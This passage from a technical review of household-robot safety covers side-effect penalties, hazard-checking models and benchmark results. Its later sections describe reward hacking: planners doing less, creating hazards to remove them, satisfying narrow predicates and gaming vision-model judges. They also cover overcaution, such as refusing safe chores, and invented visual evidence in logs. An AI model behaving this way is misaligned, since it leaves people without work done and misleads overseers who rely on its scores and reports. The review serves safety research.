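But someone would still have to write a penalty for every hazard. *ShieldVLA* uses a vision-language model to score safety against a rubric, so people don't have to label each step. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots on future safety penalties predicted by a video model. This might suit hazards that cause damage later, such as a fire, if the video model could predict that far ahead.

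### Charging for change

Side-effect penalties try to avoid the list altogether. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state of the world, $s$, with a baseline state, $s'$, such as the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing. The robot receives

$$r - \beta\, d(s; s'),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. This has the same form as SafeVLA's objective, with a fixed price and a different kind of cost.

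The task reward is meant to outweigh the penalty for necessary changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. But a robot crossing a room can walk around a vase, so breaking it brings a penalty and very little gain.

The penalty then depends on the choice of $d$ and the baseline. For example, a robot has to cook noodles on the left burner, and the right burner is already on with nobody near it. If the robot did nothing, the noodles would stay raw, the left burner would stay off and the right one would stay on.

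### Counting differences from inaction

The simplest penalty is the number of facts that differ from this baseline when the task ends. With a reward of 1 for cooked noodles and $\beta = 0.1$, the possible outcomes score as follows.

| What the robot does | Differences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks, leaves the left burner on | Noodles, left burner | 0.8 |
| Cooks, turns off the left burner | Noodles | 0.9 |
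| Cooks, turns off both burners | Noodles, right burner | 0.8 |
| Nothing | None | 0 |

This penalty teaches the robot to turn off its own burner without being told that burners are dangerous. But it penalizes switching off the right-hand burner as much as leaving the left-hand one on. It would also penalize the robot for moving a bottle of oil off the stove before cooking, even though oil on the stove is one of the hazards planted in *IS-Bench*.

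That penalty is sometimes correct, because the right burner might be keeping somebody's soup warm. Krakovna and colleagues want to discourage what they call *interference*, and they test for it in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. With the wrong baseline, the robot takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, which is an irreversible change. A count of differences cannot distinguish a burner warming soup from one left on by mistake, since both look the same in the baseline.

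It also weights every change equally, so moving a chair a few centimetres would count as much as the burner if the simulator recorded the chair's position as a fact.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure the options that the robot has removed. Let $N(x; y)$ be the smallest number of steps needed to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ is

$$R(x; y) = \gamma^{N(x;y)},$$

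with $\gamma$ at or slightly below 1, and it is 0 if there is no way to get there. *Relative reachability* averages the loss over all the states in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

Considered alone, the left burner has two states, off and on. If the robot leaves it on, "off" is one step away instead of zero, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is $(1 - 0.99)/2 = 0.005$. With $\gamma = 1$ the penalty is zero, because anyone can still turn the burner off.

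The example can be extended with a third state, a burnt-out kitchen that cannot be restored. Once the kitchen has burnt, neither "off" nor "on" can be reached, and the penalty is $(1 + 0.99 + 0)/3 = 0.66$. The penalty is therefore large for a fire but tiny for leaving the burner on. For the burner penalty to reflect the risk of fire, the calculation has to continue after the robot stops, using a model in which unattended burners start fires. Household simulators with simple on and off switches do not include such a model.

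Including the noodles makes matters worse. Cooking them is irreversible, so it receives a large penalty, while the small penalty for leaving the burner on disappears. An idle robot would need three steps to reach "noodles cooked, burner off", and the robot that left the burner on needs only one, so leaving it on does not count as a loss relative to the idle robot. Raising $\beta$ cannot help and would mostly discourage cooking.

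### Which moment to compare with

Even with a model that includes the fire, the robot has no incentive to turn off the burner if the baseline is wrong. The 2018 study recommends a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would have happened at each step if the robot had skipped only its last action. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what would follow if the robot then did nothing more.

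*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows how this fails in an example very close to a protective step. A robot must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The robot gets the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the robot has no incentive to prevent the breakage.

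The same applies to the stove. The robot would be penalized for the predicted fire when it turned the burner on, and would earn nothing to offset that penalty when it turned the burner off. A baseline that assumes the robot did nothing from the start solves this, because there the door stayed shut and the burner was never on.

However, the earlier study had good reason to reject the inaction baseline. In one of its tests, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline and a penalty for reversible changes, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. A household robot told to switch off the right burner might likewise switch it off, collect the reward and switch it on again. The stepwise baseline prevents this behaviour, which Krakovna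 and colleagues call *offsetting*, but it also removes the robot's incentive to undo a hazard it created.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The 2020 method asks why side effects matter in the first place, and answers that people will want other things done in the same place later. It pays the robot for leaving the world in a state where imagined future tasks are still easy. For a world without chance events, the extra reward at the end of the current task is

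$$r_{aux} = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))},$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$ are the numbers of steps the task would take from the robot's final state and from the state after inaction. Taking the larger of the two means that the robot earns nothing for making a task easier than it would have been by default. That removes the incentive to take the sushi.

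This worked well in small grid worlds. The robot interfered with the sushi in every run without the inaction baseline and in no runs with it. The exact method prevented all side effects in the tests it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle that puzzle, but about one side effect per run remained, compared with three without any penalty.

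In the kitchen, the result depends on which future tasks the designers imagine. Again with only the left burner:

- If the next task is to boil an egg on that burner, leaving it on costs the robot nothing.
- If the next task is to wipe the burner after turning it off, the robot has added one step and loses 1% of the reward for that task.
- If the next task is tomorrow's breakfast and the model includes the fire, the robot loses the whole reward for it.

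Krakovna and colleagues give every possible goal state the same probability and start the future task immediately. Most tasks would then be over before a fire began, so the hazard would hardly affect the reward. They suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback. To be useful in a home, the set of future tasks would have to include some that start hours later.

If the right burner would have burnt down the kitchen anyway, tomorrow's breakfast was already impossible by default and drops out of the reward. The robot then has no reason to turn off the right burner, and it also loses its reason to turn off the left one. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately exclude harm that the robot did not cause, because rewarding the robot for preventing it led to the stolen sushi. A household robot should probably make an exception for fire, but the formula doesn't include one.

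### From grid worlds to homes

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a larger test for side effects, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow or die out. Robots trained only for the task did it well but tended to cause large side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the simulation keeps running after the robot has finished, and the side-effect score averages over those later steps. A household test could similarly keep running for an hour with the stove left on after the planner outputs DONE, though it would need a simulator in which stoves can cause fires.

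SafeLife worlds are also too large for the exact calculations. Relative reachability requires comparing pairs of states, and the number of pairs grows very quickly. A kitchen with 20 objects that can each be in one of two states has about a million states and a trillion pairs of them. Instead of comparing every state, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) preserves the robot's ability to pursue a single additional goal.

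*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea in a more practical form. A robot that moves blocks between coloured regions takes into account the expected effort of later tasks. Without this foresight, it puts a block where the next task needs space and then has to move it again. With it, the robot does slightly more work at first and avoids the extra move. Counting later work in this way would make a robot tidier, but it would give little reason to turn off a burner, which adds only one quick step to the next task. Somebody would have to add the risk of fire to the model, along with the risks from the chemicals in the open cabinet and the water on the floor.

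## HomeGuard and other hazard checkers trained apart from the planner

All the methods so far train the planner, the model that controls the robot. Developers can also leave the planner unchanged and add a second model that checks for hazards and warns the planner about them. One hazard checker could serve many different robots, and training it could not damage the planner's ability to cook or clean. But this approach works only if the checker recognizes the hazard and the planner acts on the warning.

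### Naming a hazard and removing it

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognize hazards with how well they choose actions to remove them. It placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, such as an unattended stove or a phone in the sink, and tested eleven models in two roles. As a judge, the model saw the scene, the robot's goal and its actions so far, and had to report any hazard. As a planner, it had to choose the robot's next action, and it passed only if that action removed the hazard. The planner's prompt included an example in which a robot removes a different kind of hazard.

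The table gives averages over the six hazards for five of the larger models, in per cent.

| Model | Pictures only: named → removed | With a text description of the scene: named → removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples) | 52.5 → 33.1 | 92.5 → 60.1 |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 41.5 → 20.4 | 77.9 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.5 → 7.3 | 60.8 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.1 → 10.3 | 57.2 → 19.7 |
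| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8 → 6.5 | 41.0 → 7.0 |

Poor visual recognition explains part of the failure, since a text description of the objects helps a great deal. But it doesn't explain the gap, which is wider with the description than without it. Weak planning doesn't explain the gap either, since Qwen3-VL-32B, when given the description, chose the expected action on 80.7% of the steps without a hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize the task over dealing with the hazard.

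But the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. A judge can describe the hazard in its own words, while a planner has to choose one exact action immediately, so a planner that would put down the pan before turning off the stove fails. The judges also reported danger far too often. Nearly all of them flagged more than half of the scenes without a planted hazard.

Food spoilage reversed the pattern. Given only pictures, Gemini 1.5-ER named 5.6% of these hazards but removed 93.5%. This may be because the remedy, such as closing the refrigerator, is a routine part of kitchen chores, so a planner can do it without identifying any danger.

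### Passing the judge's report to the planner

If a model can name hazards that it fails to remove, an obvious remedy is to run it twice and give the planner the judge's report. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tried this with the nine open models, and eight of them improved on average. The results for Qwen3-VL-32B vary a lot by hazard:

| Hazard | Named by the judge | Removed by the planner alone | Removed with the judge's report |
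|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 75.7% | 0.7% | 71.1% |
| Property damage | 60.4% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Fire | 99.5% | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 82.4% | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Fall or trip | 16.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Spoilage | 9.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| **Average** | **57.2%** | **19.7%** | **32.5%** |

The planner almost never dealt with appliance misuse on its own, but it did so far more often with the report. However, the report made it much worse at turning off stoves, even though the judge can identify nearly every stove hazard. Two other Qwen models also got worse at this, while the remaining six of the nine models improved. The three that got worse had been the best at turning off stoves without the report. Evidently, a correct warning does not guarantee the right action, and it can even stop the planner from taking a protective step it would otherwise have taken.

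### How HomeGuard learns where to look

In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to act as the judge. The first author also led *IS-Bench*. HomeGuard takes a photograph and an instruction, such as "heat food in the microwave", and draws a box around the object the robot has to handle and another around anything nearby that could make the task dangerous. It then gives a verdict, describes the hazard and names the safety principle at stake.

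The training pictures are made from photographs of real rooms. An image editor adds a hazard to a photograph, such as a metal bowl in the microwave, and also makes a safe version with a ceramic bowl. A checker that treats every microwave as dangerous gets the safe version wrong. The full set has 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model this sequence of steps. GRPO then rewards each sampled answer $i$ by

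$$r_i = R_{fmt} + \lambda_1 R_{safe} + \lambda_2 R_{sem} + \lambda_3 R_{prin} + \gamma\,(R_{target} + R_{constraint}).$$

$R_{fmt}$ scores the format. $R_{safe}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, $R_{sem}$ measures how closely the hazard description matches the reference, and $R_{prin}$ scores the safety principle. The last two terms score the boxes, and the constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weights.

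A box's score is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. If both are squares 100 pixels wide and one sits 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 5,000 square pixels out of 15,000, and the score is 0.33.

The verdict alone would be a weak reward. About 64% of the scenes are unsafe, so a model that called every scene unsafe would earn $R_{safe}$ on almost two thirds of them. The boxes make this strategy less effective because the model also has to find the metal bowl.

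Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the box rewards by training a version of the smaller model without them. The table shows results on their own test set of 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes.

| Checker | Unsafe scenes flagged | Hazard correctly described | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| HomeGuard-4B without box rewards | 91.0% | 51.0% | 42.4% |
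| HomeGuard-4B | 90.0% | 63.7% | 22.0% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

The box rewards hardly changed how many hazards the model flagged, but they halved its false alarms. HomeGuard-8B matches or beats every other checker in the table on all three measures. It still flags about one unsafe scene in six without describing the right hazard, and a planner that follows such a warning may fix the wrong thing.

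False alarms would matter more in a home than on this test, because most household instructions are safe. If 50 of 1,000 instructions were hazardous, HomeGuard-8B would flag about 45 of those and about 125 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly three in four of its warnings would be false. Its false-alarm rate was higher on two test sets from other groups, at 25.0% and 30.7%.

### HomeGuard's effect on a planner

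Lu and colleagues also gave HomeGuard's warnings to a Qwen3-VL-8B planner on *IS-Bench*. The safe success rate (SSR) rose from 29.54% to 45.65%, and the success rate (SR) from 61.36% to 73.91%. SR may have risen because the boxes helped the planner find the right objects.

The two runs do not seem to cover the same tasks, though. The first pair of percentages fits 13 and 27 tasks out of 44, and the second fits 21 and 34 out of 46 (or the same multiples of each). The gain in safe success could be chance if the totals are 44 and 46, but it is probably real if they are three times as large.

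HomeGuard is also better suited to hazards that are visible before the robot starts, such as a stained plate. The stove in the noodle example is off at that point, so there is no active burner to put a box around, and someone would have to run the checker again after the cooking. Lu and colleagues describe their focus as static hazards in the surroundings.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, check whether each proposed action is safe. For example, watering a plant is risky if there is a power strip underneath, but moving the power strip away is safe. They trained two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, by supervised fine-tuning on 15,100 image-action pairs. They report accuracy competitive with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with far fewer false alarms. On 329 hand-made test scenes, none of the open models they compared gave the right yes-or-no verdict more than half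 the time, so the task is evidently hard for models not trained for it.

Checking proposed actions suits process conditions, but a residual hazard comes from an action the planner leaves out. EMBGuard's training data may even teach a checker to accept such omissions, because it labels a scene safe when the proposed action does not trigger the hazard present. Outputting DONE next to a lit burner would seem to count as safe under that rule.

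### A GPT-4o critic against a trained planner

SafeBranch offers the most direct comparison between watching a planner and training it. It trains a planner on pairs of the planner's own unsafe actions and their corrections. Lee and colleagues also ran the untrained planner with GPT-4o as a critic during the task. They used their 32 test tasks and two larger sets adapted from *IS-Bench*, one with an extra object in each scene and one with a different target object. Each cell gives SR / SSR in per cent.

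| Test set | Untrained planner | Untrained planner with critic | SafeBranch planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 test tasks | 65.6 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 40.6 | 59.4 / 28.1 |
| 147 tasks, extra object | 89.9 / 5.1 | 76.2 / 52.4 | 81.9 / 35.5 |
| 138 tasks, different target | 80.3 / 4.8 | 72.3 / 61.6 | 69.4 / 46.9 |

The critic produced more safe completions than the trained planner on all three sets. Its lead of 13 to 9 on the 32 tasks could be luck, but its leads of 15 to 17 points on the larger sets are much less likely to be. Safety recall (SRec) was nearly equal on the last set, at 79.3% with the critic and 79.5% with the trained planner.

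This comparison makes the critic look better than it would in a real kitchen, because the benchmark's own predicates detect the violations for it, as they do in SafeBranch's data collection. On the set with extra objects, the check before each action fired on 56 of 958 steps and was right every time, which is expected because the same program does the grading. A real kitchen has no such program, so a checker there would have to find the hazards itself, with error rates more like HomeGuard's.

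Lee and colleagues blame excessive warnings in cluttered scenes for the lower task success on the larger sets. Their log of correct warnings doesn't support this explanation, at least for the checks made before an action.

The critic also takes more computing to run. Building the SafeBranch data took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, and data collection and training took 67.1 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). An average task has eight steps, so a critic that runs at every step would match that number of calls after about 235 tasks. Lee and colleagues describe their critic this way in one place, but elsewhere they say it responds only when a predicate fires. In that case it would make 1.76 calls per task and reach the same total after about 1,066 tasks. At ten tasks a day, one robot would reach that total in less than four months, and a thousand robots would reach it in a few hours.

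### Warnings that the planner ignored

Lee and colleagues examined 46 unsafe runs on the set with extra objects. In 34 of them, the critic named the missing cleanup step but the planner left it out again, the same weakness found in the *SafetyALFRED* results.

In one run, the planner's task was to store a bottle of cleaner. It opened a cabinet, put the cleaner inside and output DONE. The critic returned an instruction to close the cabinet before finishing, but the planner produced the same plan again and left the cabinet open. The prompt's rule about when to output DONE may have contributed to this failure too.

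The other failures had different causes. In five runs, the planner had to wipe a muddy object and never soaked the rag first. The repair failed, and the software then let the original unsafe action go ahead. In six more, the planner got stuck in a loop and the run ended before the final check. (These groups account for 45 of the 46 runs.)

Some of these failures would be easy to prevent. When the critic has named the exact command, such as closing the cabinet, software could execute it without asking the planner again. The planners that Lee and colleagues trained with advice in the prompt may also be better at following it, and pairing them with a critic might work better than either method alone.

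### Advice from rules and past runs

Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, also leave the planner's weights unchanged, but give it more detailed help. The planner outputs its next command and the one it intends to issue after that. A helper model, Qwen3-VL-32B, keeps a record of objects and their states, including objects now out of view, such as a running tap. Software compares the record and the intended command with 20 safety rules. If a rule applies, the system adds instructions to the planner's prompt on how and when to deal with the hazard, along with an example from an earlier run.

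After each run, the software checks the record to see whether the planner resolved the hazard. Once enough successes or failures have accumulated, a model rewrites the instructions. For example, an early instruction was to close the refrigerator as soon as possible, and the planner opened the door and closed it before taking out the peach. The revised instruction was to close the door after removing the last item.

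On 150 *IS-Bench* tasks, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's safe success rate from 18.4% to 48.7%. Task success rose slightly, from 69.3% to 71.3%. The planner's recall on termination conditions rose from 46.2% to 89.4%, so the method does address hazards left at the end of a task.

The practical instructions seem to matter most. Safe success was 28.1% when Sima and colleagues supplied only the safety principle, and 21.3% when they supplied only examples from past runs. This is consistent with the critic's open-cabinet case, in which naming the problem was not enough.

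Newer models still completed many tasks unsafely when given only the ordinary prompt. GPT-5.2 completed 78.0% of the tasks but only 28.0% safely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 88.0% but only 25.8% safely.

The 30.3-point gain may be somewhat inflated because runs on some of the 150 tasks apparently shaped the instructions. In a separate experiment, the method learned from 60 tasks and was tested on 90 others, where safe success still rose substantially, from 17.8% to 42.2%. The rules cover about 80% of the hazards in *IS-Bench*, and a home could contain many that they don't cover.

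This gain is not directly comparable to SafeBranch's 25 points. The planners differ in size (8 billion parameters against 32 billion), and SafeBranch's planner runs on its own, while the memory method calls a second model at every step. The tests differ even more. The same unmodified model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scores 25.2% in the experiments by Sima and colleagues but 3.1% in those by Lee and colleagues.

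Tasks without hazards could account for most of that difference. All 32 SafeBranch test tasks define a hazard, but by Lee and colleagues' count, 40 to 51 of the 150 tasks do not. If the planner finished those at its average rate of 70.5%, they would make up 28 to 36 of its roughly 38 safe successes. Its safe success rate on the remaining tasks would then be about 2 to 9%, a range that includes the 3.1% it scored on the SafeBranch test.

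## How a planner can raise its safety score without making the home safer

A safety score is a proxy for what a household wants, a home without hazards. Training can raise the score without making the home safer, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a reward is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. It adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists reward hacking as one reason a planner may choose unsafe actions even when it perceives the scene correctly.

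Hardly anyone seems to have looked for reward hacking in household planners. A search of papers posted since June 2025 found none that tested a trained household planner for it, although a single search can miss work. The paper with the closest title, *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025), claims to detect reward hacking in embodied AI, but its experiments use 1,000 samples from a dataset of chatbot conversations. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from other kinds of robot, or from working out what a given score would reward.

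### Doing less

A planner can avoid leaving the stove on by never lighting it. Suppose a planner cooks in ten tasks and turns the stove off in four of them. Further training then makes it give up before lighting the stove in five of the six tasks where it used to leave the stove on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stove off in the final state | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Safety recall (SRec) | 4 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
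| Safe success rate (SSR) | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Success rate (SR) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The planner has not learned to turn off any more stoves, but its score more than doubles when only the final state is checked. Safety recall also doubles, because a stove that is never turned on triggers no condition and is left out of the denominator. Five fewer burners stay lit, which is a real benefit, but a robot that did nothing would achieve that too.

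SSR does not reward giving up, since it requires a finished task. But it can rise when a planner only gets better at finishing tasks that define no hazard. *IS-Bench* has 51 such tasks out of 161, so a planner that went from finishing half of them to finishing all of them would gain about 16 points of SSR.

A model can have high recall and still be of little use. When Lu and colleagues listed the exact conditions in the prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B met every process condition it triggered but finished fewer than 2% of the tasks.

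There is little evidence that trained household planners raise their safety scores by doing less. Lee and colleagues attribute idleness to whole-run DPO, but their results don't show it clearly. On their test set with an extra object in each scene, a planner trained this way finished 61.3% of tasks, down from 89.9% before training. But its safety recall stayed at about 24%, and its SSR rose from 5.1% to 11.8%, which idleness cannot produce. In their printed example, the planner takes an unsafe shortcut to the goal instead of stalling. The late SFT checkpoint that finished only three tasks, all safely, is a clearer case of doing less. However, SFT has no safety reward to exploit, so training had probably damaged the planner. The rewards in SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa score an idle plan higher than a finished one that leaves a hazard, but neither study reports a planner that learned to exploit this.

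A better-documented version of the problem occurs with robot arms, where the robot does less because it is clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models on matched pairs of safe and unsafe scenes. For example, the robot might have to put a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. The movements are nearly the same, so a robot that can do the safe task should be able to do the unsafe one.

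If the robot fails at the hazardous task, it may have refused or dropped the power bank. Chen and colleagues separate these cases by recording three events. An *attempt* means the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, a *commit* means the robot reaches a position from which the hazard is imminent, and a *success* means it completes the task. A robot that reaches the socket and then loses its grip has committed without succeeding.

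In the task of pushing an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA committed to the hazardous action in 62% of runs and completed it in 34%. Another model, VLA-Adapter, committed to it in 46% and completed it in 36%. NORA completed the action slightly less often because it failed more often after committing to it. Chen and colleagues warn that a low rate of completed hazards is not evidence of refusal.

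Chen and colleagues got a more convincing gain from refusal training, in which they added demonstrations of backing away from unsafe tasks to the training data of a model called π0. Averaged over the tasks, its completed hazards fell from 33% to 4% and its commits from 61% to 6%. Its success on the safe tasks stayed at 36%, so the drop can't be explained by the model becoming clumsier. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look or sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby, which Chen and colleagues think suggests that the model relied partly on surface cues.

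### Making a hazard in order to remove it

A bonus for every hazard removed, meant to encourage protective steps, also rewards the robot for creating hazards and then removing them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and therefore makes more of them.

In the noodle task, suppose the planner earns 1 for cooked noodles and 0.2 each time it turns off a lit stove. It cooks and turns off the stove in five commands, for a total of 1.2. If a run can last 30 commands, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the planner has 24 left after reserving one for DONE. It can use them to switch the stove on and off 12 more times, which adds 2.4. Discounting by 0.99 per step reduces these extra bonuses to about 2.0, still twice the reward for the noodles.

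Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to remove the profit from such loops. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state $s$ of the home a value $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the planner for changes in potential. A step from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $\Phi$ be −0.2 when the stove is on and 0 when it is off, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Switching the stove on earns $0.99 \times (-0.2) - 0 = -0.198$. Switching it off again earns $0 - (-0.2) = 0.2$, but one step later, so discounting reduces this to 0.198. The loop is worth exactly zero.

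The same happens with any sequence of steps, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a run of $n$ steps everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping does not change which behaviour is best. This is usually an advantage, but it is a drawback for training protective steps. In a task that ends, the guarantee requires the potential to return to zero at the end, whatever state the home is in. A planner that leaves the stove on then recovers the 0.198 it lost by lighting it, so if leaving the stove on was the best plan under the task reward, it remains the best plan after shaping.

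The designer can give up the guarantee and keep the potential at −0.2 when the run ends with the stove on. After five steps, that lowers the planner's return by $0.2 \times 0.99^5 = 0.19$, while the extra command to turn the stove off lowers it by only about 0.01. The planner therefore gets a higher return by turning the stove off, and it still gains nothing from the loop. This incentive is simply a penalty on the final state. Shaping only spreads the penalty over the run, which can make learning faster.

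Shaping also gives no net penalty for a hazard that the planner creates and later removes. If the planner puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate, the reward for wiping cancels the penalty for putting the apple there. Process conditions therefore need a separate penalty that later steps cannot cancel.

No trained household planner in the studies covered here has created hazards in order to be rewarded for removing them. Safe-Align and SafeBranch train on preference pairs, and SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa score each plan once, so none of them gives a separate reward for each hazard removed. Loops of this kind have occurred elsewhere. Ng and colleagues recount a case in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal and not penalised for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

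Safety recall creates a weak form of the same incentive. If the benchmark lists a condition for a cabinet, a planner that opens the cabinet, closes it and stops has met every condition it triggered. Recall counts each condition only once per task, so opening and closing the cabinet again doesn't raise the score.

### Satisfying the predicate and nothing else

A predicate covers one fact about the home. If the requirement is `(not (open cabinet))`, a planner meets it by shutting the cabinet, even if the bleach inside is now touching the bread. If the requirement is that no oil is on the stove, the planner can put the bottle on the floor, where somebody may trip over it. Both runs would count as safe unless the task also has a condition about what is next to the food or on the floor. Some *IS-Bench* conditions forbid two objects from being next to each other, so a rule about bleach and bread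 could be written in the same format, but somebody has to think of such rules for each task.

The test set with extra objects has a gap of this kind. Lee and colleagues drew some of the added objects from a list of hazards, including carving knives, wine glasses and power strips. However, each scene keeps only the safety conditions of the original task, so a planner loses no points for leaving the knife at the edge of a worktop or putting a dripping cloth on the power strip. The reported SSR of 35.5% on that set therefore measures whether the planner still handles the original hazards when a new object is in view.

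These are faults in what the tests measure, and nobody has shown that a trained planner exploits them. Even if none does, the score can mislead, because it is the same whether or not the planner has learned about unlisted hazards.

### Protection that nobody needs

A planner can also raise its score by taking protective steps whether or not they are needed. If it wipes every plate before use, it will wipe the stained ones. If it switches off every appliance before it finishes, none will be on at the end, but it will also have switched off a slow cooker that was cooking someone's dinner.

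Such a planner would lose little on *IS-Bench*, because extra commands don't affect SR, SSR or safety recall unless they undo the goal, break a condition or use up the limit of 30 commands. Lee and colleagues report that the reference plans average 5.8 steps and the scenes 8.3 objects. A planner could therefore carry out an average plan, add one unnecessary command for every object in an average scene, and still have about half of its commands left.

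The planner prompt in SafeBranch includes a rule against needless protective steps. It tells the planner to look for visible dirt, stains or spills before any cleaning action and to skip the cleaning if it sees none. Lee and colleagues also write that SFT tends to make household planners produce safe behaviours out of context, but they don't report how often this happens, and their example is a planner stuck in a loop.

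Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, measured a related kind of overcaution in GPT-4 planners that could carry out or refuse household instructions. Ordinary planners refused fewer than 10% of the unsafe instructions. A prompt that required safety reasoning raised this to 85%, but the planner then also refused up to 40% of the safe instructions and completed only 32% of them. A score based only on unsafe instructions would miss this drawback. When several models debated each instruction, the planner refused 92% of the unsafe ones and completed 73% of the safe ones. The researchers did not train a planner, and refusing a chore is different from adding a step to it, but both can come from treating everything as dangerous.

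Training with a reward can also make a model overcautious. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that look at an image and decide whether to answer a question or refuse. It finds that they game the reward in three main ways: refusing harmless questions, inventing visual evidence, and giving template answers. Invented evidence would be a particular problem in a household planner that gives a reason with each command. The planner could learn to write that a plate looks stained whenever it is about to wipe one, and the wiping would seem sensible to anyone who read the log.

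### Pleasing a model that acts as judge

A program can read from the simulator's state whether the stove is on. In a real kitchen, a vision-language model would probably have to judge this from pictures, and a planner can learn to get high scores from this judge without meeting the safety requirement. This mechanism has the most evidence from trained robots, though the judges in those cases scored task success rather than safety.

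*SOLE-R1* (2026) used general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as the only source of reward for robot learning. They failed mainly through reward hacking, in which robots learned behaviour that raised the model's estimate of progress without solving the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports the same pattern in a nut-assembly task, where the predicted reward climbed throughout training but the robot never succeeded. The errors that robots exploit can be obvious. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the maximum score to a run that ended with a toy monkey still held above the towel where it belonged.

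A stricter threshold for accepting a verdict of success helps somewhat. In *VLAW* (2026), a small judge model too often judged failures to be successes. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives.

This problem can occur even when task success rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates success from eight video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed at the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer runs rose by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, the share of wrong-drawer runs rose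 from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer.

Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, which made it seem trustworthy, but in most failures the robot achieved little, and such runs are easy to give low scores. Runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer look like progress. Before training, they scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.64 average for successes and well above the 0.32 average for all runs.

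Training raises the frequency of whatever scores above average, so it raised both. Luo and colleagues express this with a standard formula. Suppose that training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the robot's behaviour has moved from its starting point. If every run with outcome $c$ gets the score $r_c$, and $p_0(c)$ is the outcome's share of runs before training, its share afterwards is

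$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\,e^{r_{c'}/\beta}}.$$

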